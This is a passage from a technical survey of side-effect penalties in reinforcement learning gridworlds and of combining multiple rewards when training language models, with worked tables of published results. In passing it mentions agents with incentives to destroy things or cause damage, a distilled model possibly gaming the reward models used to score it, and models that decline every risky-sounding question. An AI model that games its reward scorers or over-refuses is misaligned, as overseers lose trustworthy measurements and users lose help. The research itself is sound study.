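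| Behaviour | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take the longer route and push it aside | 43 | 43 |
| Leave the box alone and never reach the goal | −100 | −100 |

The last row follows from the limit of 100 steps per episode. Leike and colleagues accepted that an idle agent might score worse than a careless one, because they wanted the hidden score to reflect everything the designer cares about, including the task. The score therefore can't measure attainability, since the idle agent leaves the box movable and still gets the lowest score.

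Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned a high visible reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. The researchers don't blame the algorithms, because neither has a mechanism for avoiding side effects. The result is still useful as a control, because it shows that an ordinary agent doesn't take the longer route in this environment. If it had, a safer agent's success there wouldn't be evidence that its safety method worked.

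### Changing the goal partway

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, added the change of goal. As in the game from Turner's thesis, a person reveals the true reward only after the agent has been acting for a while. They prove that the best policy until that moment balances the average reward over all plausible goals against the average attainable value when the news arrives. If the agent has a fixed probability $p$ of learning the goal at each step, it can treat the problem as an ordinary one with the reward

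$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V_R^*(s)]$$

and a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. When $p$ is close to 0, the agent does best by maximising the average reward. As $p$ rises, keeping goals attainable matters more.

For their experiments, they used the Options and Damage worlds from the first AUP tests. They trained an ordinary agent and an AUP agent on the visible reward, let each act for 10 steps, and then scored it on a reward $R$ that neither had seen:

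$$\sum_{i=0}^{9} \gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^{10}\, V_R^*(s_{10})$$

The sum is the reward the agent earned on the new goal before that goal was revealed, and the last term is the reward it could still earn. The expected total is the delayed specification score. The table shows how much higher the AUP agent scored.

| New goal | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards, average lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
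| 1,000 random rewards, share with AUP ahead | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

The random rewards were between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.996 no return could exceed 250. The average lead was about 6% of that maximum in Options and 0.5% in Damage, so the accident made little difference to a typical random goal, even in these tiny worlds.

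The last row is better evidence of flexibility. The AUP agent hadn't pushed the crate into the corner, but it could still do so if the new goal required it, and it lost only the reward it had missed in the first 10 steps. The ordinary agent had already pushed the crate into the corner and couldn't get it out again.

### Retained value

The delayed specification score adds past earnings to future prospects and then averages over goals, so one ruined goal can go unnoticed among many intact ones. A more direct measure would look only at what is left, one goal at a time. Stop the agent at time $t$, give it goal $i$, and divide the attainable value there by the attainable value at the start. Then take the lowest ratio:

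$$\kappa_i(t) = \frac{V_i^*(s_t)}{V_i^*(s_0)} \qquad\qquad \kappa(t) = \min_i \kappa_i(t)$$

We can call this measure retained value. It is a new proposal, not a published benchmark. A value of 0 means that at least one goal has become unattainable.

For example, suppose a robot has an hour to shelve ten crates, for a reward of 1 each. Its owner will then ask for the tools in either the red cupboard or the blue one, and fetching them is worth 10. The fastest way to shelve the crates permanently blocks the blue cupboard.

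| Agent | Task reward | Ratio for red | Ratio for blue | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Idle | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The idle robot scores highest on retained value, and the fast robot scores highest on task reward. Both columns are needed to see that the careful robot did most of its work and stayed flexible. The fast robot's average ratio is 0.5. If there were 30 cupboards and one were blocked, the average would be 0.97, but the lowest ratio would still be 0.

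The new goal should get the same number of steps in both calculations, or the ratio will fall just because time has passed. Each goal also needs a meaningful zero, because dividing removes the units but doesn't cancel a constant added to every outcome. If the owner added 90 points to every outcome, the blocked cupboard's ratio would rise from 0 to 0.9.

If the task itself rules out a goal, as making an omelette rules out keeping the eggs whole, every useful agent scores 0. The designer should leave such goals off the list.

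If people may want two goals achieved together, the combination needs its own entry in the list of goals. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues expected simple goals to be enough, because an agent that avoids breaking each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. This is true of vases, but not of two goals that draw on one battery, which may hold enough charge for either goal but not for both.

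Retained value counts losses that the agent didn't cause, as does a penalty with a starting-state baseline. This suits a designer who wants to know whether the goal is still attainable. Finding out whether the agent caused the loss requires a comparison with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

The attainable value assumes that the agent can carry out the best policy. This assumption fails in another world by Leike and colleagues, where an agent on its way to a gold coin can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which it acts at random 90% of the time. The best policy still leads straight to the gold, so the ratio would stay close to 1, but the agent can no longer follow that policy. An agent that used Q-learning drank the whisky because Q-learning makes the same assumption, while one that used Sarsa, which learns from what the agent does, walked round it. To detect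 such a loss, the experimenter has to let the agent itself pursue the new goal.

### The standard worlds with several goals

Research on agents with several rewards has its own test worlds, which serve a different purpose. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent steers a submarine to one of several treasures. In the original version, the nearest is worth 1 and lies one step away, while the richest is worth 124 and takes 19 steps. The submarine can reverse any move until it takes a treasure, which ends the episode, so every treasure stays reachable for as long as the goal can still change.

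In Resource Gathering, the agent leaves home to collect gold and gems and has to bring them back. Enemies guard two of the cells. Each time the agent enters one of these, it has a 10% chance of being attacked and losing whatever it is carrying. A trip that crosses a guarded cell on the way out and on the way back succeeds 81% of the time. The environment tests how the agent weighs risk against reward. If an attacked agent can set out from home again, an attack doesn't make either resource unattainable.

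MO-Gymnasium, a software library of environments that return a list of rewards, includes both worlds and simulated robots. Rajapakse and colleagues used three of the robot tasks. HalfCheetah and Swimmer reward speed and energy saving, while Ant rewards distance along each of two axes. Unless it has fallen over, an Ant that has walked along one axis can still turn and follow the other, having lost only time.

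Researchers usually compare methods in these worlds by hypervolume. With two goals, each policy's returns are plotted as a point, and the hypervolume is the area between these points and a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them. A set of policies with a large hypervolume is useful to an owner who will pick one policy before the robot starts.

But hypervolume doesn't show whether a robot can still pursue each goal while it works. Suppose one method finds two policies that bake cake or toast immediately, with returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another finds two policies that make dough, wait a step and then bake, with returns of (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). With a reference point of (−1, −1), the first method has a hypervolume of 3 and the second has 2.8, even though each of the first method's policies makes the other dish unattainable from the first step.

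Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023), in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, come closer to testing a change of goal. They point out that priorities can change in real time, for instance when a new user arrives. Their agent keeps a small set of "steppingstone" policies, each suited to a range of weights, and develops a specialised policy from the nearest one. It did significantly better than two existing methods when the environment changed, and about as well when it didn't. But a stored policy for a goal is useful only if the agent can still reach that goal from its current state.

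### Larger worlds

Grid worlds with a single crate don't show whether a penalty would work where an agent can cause many kinds of damage. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a larger test from Conway's Game of Life. In this game, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The agent earns rewards for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones, but the boards also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward.

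The hidden side-effect score measures how far the green cells are from where they would have been if the agent had never acted. Some boards grow new cells at random, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare average positions over 1,000 steps after the episode, with and without the agent's earlier actions. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the extra steps also let the board settle.

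Wainwright and Eckersley's first agents had no safety training. Side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as the agents learned to concentrate on the task, but further gains in skill didn't make them safer. The researchers then penalised the agents for every cell that differed from the starting board. Large penalties made the agents do nothing. Where cells grew at random, the penalty gave the agents an incentive to destroy the source of the growth, much as the sushi robot had an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

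*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. These worlds have billions of states, so the agent can't learn a value for each one. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became its only auxiliary reward. It spent a million steps learning Q-values for that reward and then 3.9 million learning the task, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1, though the schedule differed slightly for some tasks. The table compares AUP with the same algorithm without the penalty.

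| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

These results show that AUP can work outside tiny grids without reducing the agent's reward. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose the settings using only the first task, where AUP reduced side effects the most. When they reran that task with the default settings and new sets of levels, side effects were just over half those of the ordinary agent, compared with 28% before. They also tested agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, although AUP still outperformed the ordinary agent when every episode had a new level.

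An agent with a simple penalty for changing cells caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on the last two tasks in the table, but it earned less reward. Turner and colleagues point out that nothing on those boards changes by itself, so this penalty closely tracks the hidden score. On the board with random growth, the same agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

They can't fully explain why one auxiliary reward was enough. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most rewards, so almost any one of them will reflect the damage. If so, adding more auxiliary rewards should do no harm, but agents with four or eight did poorly. An auxiliary reward based on a random formula instead of the trained network roughly halved side effects on the board with random growth, but made no difference when the task was to remove patterns.

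SafeLife tests attainability only indirectly. Its score counts any lasting change to the green cells, even one the agent could repair, and the agent never receives a new goal. Turner and colleagues suggested estimating the delayed specification score in SafeLife, which would test attainability more directly.

The newer *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs five of the original gridworlds with five text scenarios, including a database migration and a software deployment. The agent receives a description of the layout and its possible actions, but not of what is dangerous. It must learn this from experience, with the help of one-bit warnings. This tests whether an agent can learn what a hidden score penalizes. With a real database, a warning that came after an irreversible deletion would be too late to save the data, even if the agent applied the lesson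 to the next database.

### What can make a result misleading

In most of these worlds, doing nothing is harmless. That favours every method that compares actions with the no-op, and it lets a designer start with a heavy penalty at no risk. A fairer set of tests would include some worlds where waiting also makes a goal unattainable, as it does for the battery robot.

Many tests also let the agent or the experimenter calculate values from a perfect model. For the delayed specification score, the researchers computed the auxiliary values exactly. An agent that has to learn without such a model may discover that a step is irreversible only by taking it, and scores recorded after training leave out those steps. In a toy environment by Leike and colleagues where water destroys the robot, both standard algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times.

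Short tests miss slow losses, such as the 1% per step that a stepwise penalty can allow. An agent stopped after 10 such steps still has 90% of the attainable value. Measuring retained value at several times would show the decline.

A few runs can easily miss a rare failure. If a method gets the crate stuck in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance of seeing no failure in five runs and a 12% chance of seeing none in 20. Leike and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times but dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable. Dropping them is reasonable for studying what an algorithm learns when training succeeds, but a safety test should keep the worst runs. In SafeLife, most agents had 18 runs on each task, but those runs shared only four sets of levels, and the results varied with the set.

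The choice of goals can decide the outcome. A designer who knows that the crate matters can include a goal that needs it, whereas losing the crate hardly affects an agent's ability to earn random rewards. Using the hidden score to set the penalty weight creates a similar problem. Wainwright and Eckersley say researchers should use their side-effect score only for testing. They would also count it as cheating to train an agent with a penalty that singles out the green cells. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the method would write the goals, and the designer would fix the weight before the test.

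A test can also be too simple to separate good rules from bad ones. In two toy worlds, Options and Damage, Turner and colleagues tried a version of AUP without the absolute value. The printed formula subtracts any rise in the auxiliary values from the reward, so a fall in those values becomes a bonus. An agent trained on it should have a reason to destroy options, yet it behaved exactly like the AUP agent in both worlds. Unless the printed formula differs from the one they ran, these two worlds can't distinguish a penalty for losing options from a reward for losing them.

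## Training language models on several rewards

Developers of language models also have to combine rewards. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The model usually receives rewards only when the answer is finished.

Some rewards come from people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and harmless can train a separate reward model for each goal. Other rewards come from programs that check whether an answer is correct, follows a required format or stays within a length limit.

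A single bad answer in training doesn't make a goal unreachable, so a language model loses the ability to pursue a goal more gradually than an agent that pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out. The usual sign is one reward stalling or falling while the total rises. For example, a model that learns to decline every question that sounds risky becomes more harmless but less helpful.

### Rewarding answers that are good on every goal

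Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a combination rule for this case. A standard reward model gives each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of people preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$\sigma\left(r(y) - r(y')\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Only differences between scores mean anything, so the developer chooses a reference answer that counts as good enough. For each goal $i$, the transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference, and the model trains on the sum:

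$$u(y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgments on each goal are independent, $e^{u}$ is the probability that the answer is good on every goal.

For example, compare two answers:

| Answer | Chance of passing on helpfulness | Chance of passing on harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Chance of passing on both |
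|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| One-sided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The balanced and one-sided answers have equal raw scores when measured from the references. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and at a standard penalty strength the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^u$. With the transformed scores, the balanced answer's probability therefore rises by a factor of 1.8 relative to the one-sided answer's. The transformation also gives the model little reward for tiny improvements. When an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the raw score makes that answer ten times as likely, while the transformed score makes it only 1% more likely.

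The curve works much like soft maximin. An answer that matches the reference on a goal gets −0.69 for that goal, and no improvement can raise this above 0. If both raw scores start at their references, no gain in helpfulness can make up for a fall of more than about 1.1 points in the raw harmlessness score.

The independence assumption matters most when goals conflict. Suppose half of readers would find a blunt medical answer helpful and half would find it harmless. The formula gives a 25% chance that a reader finds it both helpful and harmless. But if the readers who find it helpful are the same readers who find it harmful, the true chance is 0. Separate reward models can't be used to detect this, because each one predicts judgments on a single goal.

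Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. An answer won if it beat the starting model's median answer on both goals, according to a larger reward model that they hadn't used in training. Answers from the transformed sum won more often than those from the best weighted sum they found, at every distance from the starting model. The transformed sum also did better when they drew up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. That test involves no training, so the advantage must come from how the rewards are combined. The weighted sum more often produced answers with one high reward and one low one.

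The developer still has to tune the reference used to transform a reward. Wang and colleagues chose a fairly demanding reference for helpfulness, the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers, because the best weighted sum had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6. In a test on helpfulness alone, using the same fixed reference for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the reward untransformed.

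Later researchers have kept the idea of favouring the weakest reward. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RVPO, which uses a soft minimum. But much of the work from 2026 concerns a problem at a different step, when the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

### What group normalisation discards

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

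$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result $A_j$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes answer $j$ more or less likely. With several rewards, the common practice is to add them and then normalise the total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalizing the summed rewards discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap between the totals. An answer that satisfies both goals therefore gets no more credit than one that satisfies a single goal.

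Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales across the whole batch of prompts. Before that last step, the advantages are:

| What the second answer achieves that the first doesn't | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both goals | 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
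| One goal, while losing the other | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row covers mutually exclusive goals, where GDPO doesn't help. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), and they write that GDPO yields non-zero advantages. Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added. So if every answer achieves exactly one of the two goals, the model gets no signal to change its mixture of answers. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it gets a signal to give up the second goal.

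### Results on tools and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for choosing the right tool and inputs and another for following the required format. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, while GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. The researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which does distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. This version reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format.

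Next, they trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
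| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All three models became less accurate on AIME under both GRPO and GDPO, although correctness was one of the two rewards. In the smallest model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then regained most of what it had lost under GDPO, but under GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 steps. Accuracy often rose on easier tests. For example, the smallest model trained with GDPO improved from 62.0% to 69.0% on AMC problems.

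Whether this counts as losing a goal depends on whether the owner needs short answers or would wait for correct ones. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison, they also counted answers that were both correct and short enough. After 50 steps of GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy across five tests had fallen from 64.7% to 57.5%, but the share of answers that met both conditions had risen from 36.3% to 56.5%.

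Zheng and colleagues' results make the advantage of GDPO less certain than it first appeared. After 50 training steps, GRPO was 0.8 to 1.4 points more accurate than GDPO on all three models and produced more answers that were both correct and short. Liu and colleagues trained for 500 steps, so GDPO's benefit may appear only later in training.

Results for format vary even more. With GDPO and the same 1.5B Qwen model, Liu and colleagues measured 80.7% correct format and Zheng and colleagues 97.1%, while Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, measured 8.8%. The tests and settings differ, but a likely reason is that models learn the format abruptly, so a short run can end before they have learned it. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained with GDPO learned it slowly and inconsistently with small groups of answers, but reliably with groups of 16 or 32.

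### Changing the weights during training

Group size matters because a reward teaches the model nothing when every answer in a group earns the same amount. If each answer earns a yes-or-no reward with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

In a group of four answers, the chance that some earn a reward and others don't is 88% if half of all answers earn it, but only 19% if 5% or 95% do. Normalising can't create a signal when all four answers get the same reward, so goals that are rarely or almost always met have little influence even under GDPO.

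Zheng and colleagues' method, DARA, measures in each batch how often every reward varies within a group. It multiplies a reward's advantages by

$$w_k = \min\left(5,\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\max}}{\pi_k}}\right)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of groups in which reward $k$ varies and $\pi_{\max}$ is the highest such share. If correctness varies in 80% of groups and length in 5%, the length reward gets a weight of 4. On the 7B model, two versions of DARA brought 99% of training answers within the length limit after 50 and 56 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO.

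But speeding up one goal can slow another. The version that strengthens both positive and negative advantages cut the share of overlong answers on the tests to 1.1%, but its accuracy was 56.0%, below GDPO's. The rule favours any reward that seldom varies, even when that is because the model has almost mastered it. A rival method, SA-MRPO, instead weights each reward by how far it is from its maximum. That seems better suited to protecting a neglected goal, provided the model can reach the maximum.

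Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a new goal displaces an old one. They added a third reward to the tool task, for reasoning in at most 16 words. Under GDPO, the rate of correct formatting fell from 97.1% to 94.4% on average, and from 91.4% to 83.2% in multi-turn conversations. Under the same version of DARA, the average fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they added a reward for programs that run without errors. On one set of coding problems, the error rate fell from 13.2% to 2.5% with almost no downside, but on another, the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

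Researchers are still developing ways to adjust reward weights during training, and no method is established as best. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) proposes two schemes, one guided by growth in hypervolume and the other by gradients. *SAW* (2026) adapts the weights to the stage of training. It shows that fixed weights are awkward because rewards level off at different times. In tool calling with equal weights, correctness levels off early while format is still changing, whereas in mathematics the length reward levels off first.

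Overlap between rewards also complicates weighting. If two of three equally weighted rewards measure nearly the same thing, that goal has about two thirds of the influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) proposes a statistical correction to remove this overlap. The correction can turn a reward's effective weight negative, and when two rewards were almost identical, training drove down the one with the smaller stated weight. With four rewards, accuracy on new problems was 0.03 lower than with GDPO, on a scale from 0 to 1.

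Some apparent conflicts between rewards arise because the whole answer gets credit for something only part of it achieved. For example, if an answer has a correct tool call but a broken layout, every token gets the same combined advantage. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assign each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. To find those tokens, they run the model on its own answer again, with and without the information the checking program used, and measure where its predictions change. They report faster learning and better results on three kinds of task. The method should help when goals depend on different parts of an answer, but not when they require different answers.

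### Making one reward depend on another

Liu and colleagues tried to remedy the AIME losses by reducing the weight on the length reward. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

What worked better was to reward a short answer only if it was also correct:

| Answer | Plain sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
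| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer earns the same reward as a long correct one, and giving short wrong answers is much easier to learn. With the conditional reward and GDPO, the 7B model's AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. However, 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 0.2%. Changing the length weight also now had a steady, predictable effect.

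The conditional reward resembles a strict priority within each answer. It shares the weakness of such priorities, because the model gets no reward for brevity on a problem it never solves. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how, without the condition, length penalties can make answers suddenly much shorter and far less accurate.

A developer can also set a minimum for each reward and enforce it with Lagrange multipliers, as with goals that share a budget. Moskovitz and colleagues applied this approach to RLHF in 2023. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that finding the right minimums required access to the true quality of the answers, which reward models only estimate.

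### Averaging and merging models

All these methods fix one compromise during training. Ramé and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, in *Rewarded soups*. The developer trains a separate copy of the same model on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

Someone can later move $\lambda$ towards one goal or the other without more training. The merged model is a single new policy, unlike a random choice between the two copies, so its rewards can be above or below the average of theirs. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that this kind of merging needs copies with a common starting point.

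The number of models a developer needs depends on how the goals conflict. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the goals agree, one model serves every weighting of them. If the best compromises lie on a straight line between two specialist models, mixing those two is enough. If the best compromises lie on a curve that bulges outwards, the developer also needs models trained for the compromises in between.

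Newer methods often use distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and learns from the probabilities that a specialist teacher model assigns at each token. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compares performance on each skill with that of a model trained by reinforcement learning on that skill alone, a comparison most studies leave out. All the models started from the same 3-billion-parameter model.

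| Training | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 |
| A separate model for each skill | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 |
| One model, all skills mixed | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 |
| Simple distillation from the specialists | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 |
| Improved distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 |

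Simple distillation kept only 35.6% of the specialists' average gain, while the improved version kept 83.4%. Much of the loss came from an imbalance in scale. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their short answers supplied less than 1% of the tokens that drove learning. Gao and colleagues corrected this imbalance and gave more training to the skills that were furthest behind their teachers.

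Each prompt in that study belongs to one skill, so the goals compete for the model's capacity and training time but never within a single answer. Wang, Bao and colleagues studied rewards that apply to the same answer. They trained one teacher mainly for usefulness and another mainly for harmlessness, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and distilled both into one student. The student also continued to train on the balanced reward. These are the scores for a 7B Qwen model:

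| Model | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both with GDPO | 4.990 | 6.006 |
| Usefulness teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 |
| Student | 5.115 | 6.176 |

The student nearly matched whichever teacher was better on each goal, which means that much of GDPO's shortfall came from poor training rather than an unavoidable conflict between the goals. However, the same reward models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the student may partly have learned to score well on those models without meeting the goals as well as its scores suggest.

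Even a specialist doesn't always achieve the best attainable result on its own goal. In the Llama experiments, the model trained on both goals was more useful than the usefulness teacher and more harmless than the harmlessness teacher. On the tool task, a teacher with a weight of 0.9 on format reached 97.5% correct format and was about as accurate as the accuracy teacher, so reweighting alone had already solved the problem there.

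Developers already use this approach in released models. The technical report for *Solar Open 2* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, including ones for safety and for declining to answer. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that its merged model matches or beats the strongest teacher in most domains.

Merging can also damage skills that the training doesn't target. In one test from *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a student trained on large teachers' written answers recovered 99.3% of the teachers' skill but lost 14.8 points on tasks outside the training. A student that learned from feedback on its own answers recovered only 73.3% but lost 3.3 points. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra guard against such losses by using an earlier version of the student as an extra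 teacher. This teacher works rather like an auxiliary reward, since it preserves abilities that the current training doesn't cover.

### Where the toy results carry over

Differences in reward scale cause almost the same problem when training language models. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when raw rewards are added before normalising, the one that varies more dominates, and accuracy peaks early and then gradually falls. Adjusting the weights is also a weak remedy here, since halving the length weight had little effect. Letting one goal take priority helps here too.

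The theorem that most combination rules have no equivalent ordinary reward is less of a problem for language models. Their state includes the whole text so far, so they fall under the exception that Skalse and Abate make for tree-like environments. A developer can apply a non-linear rule to each finished answer, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do. The problem remains for rules about averages over many answers, such as a requirement that 99% of them be harmless.

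One meaning of attainability for a language model is that it can still learn to serve a goal during training. If no answer ever earns the reward for that goal, group normalisation gives no training signal, so the model can't learn to serve the goal however large its weight. If training caused the problem, the developer can return to a copy of the model saved earlier, whereas the robot in the crate example can't undo getting a crate stuck in a corner.

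The other meaning concerns what the model can still do partway through a task. Once an answer passes 4,000 tokens, it can no longer meet the length limit. A model that operates software can also lose options by deleting a file or sending a payment. The tool-calling rewards compare the model's call with a reference and don't measure what the call makes impossible afterwards. None of these experiments changes a model's goal partway through a task, so they don't test penalties on lost options for language models. They also don't explain why the models in the homeostasis tests balanced their goals at first and then pursued only one. That failure appeared only over many steps, while the scores in these experiments come from separate answers or short exchanges.
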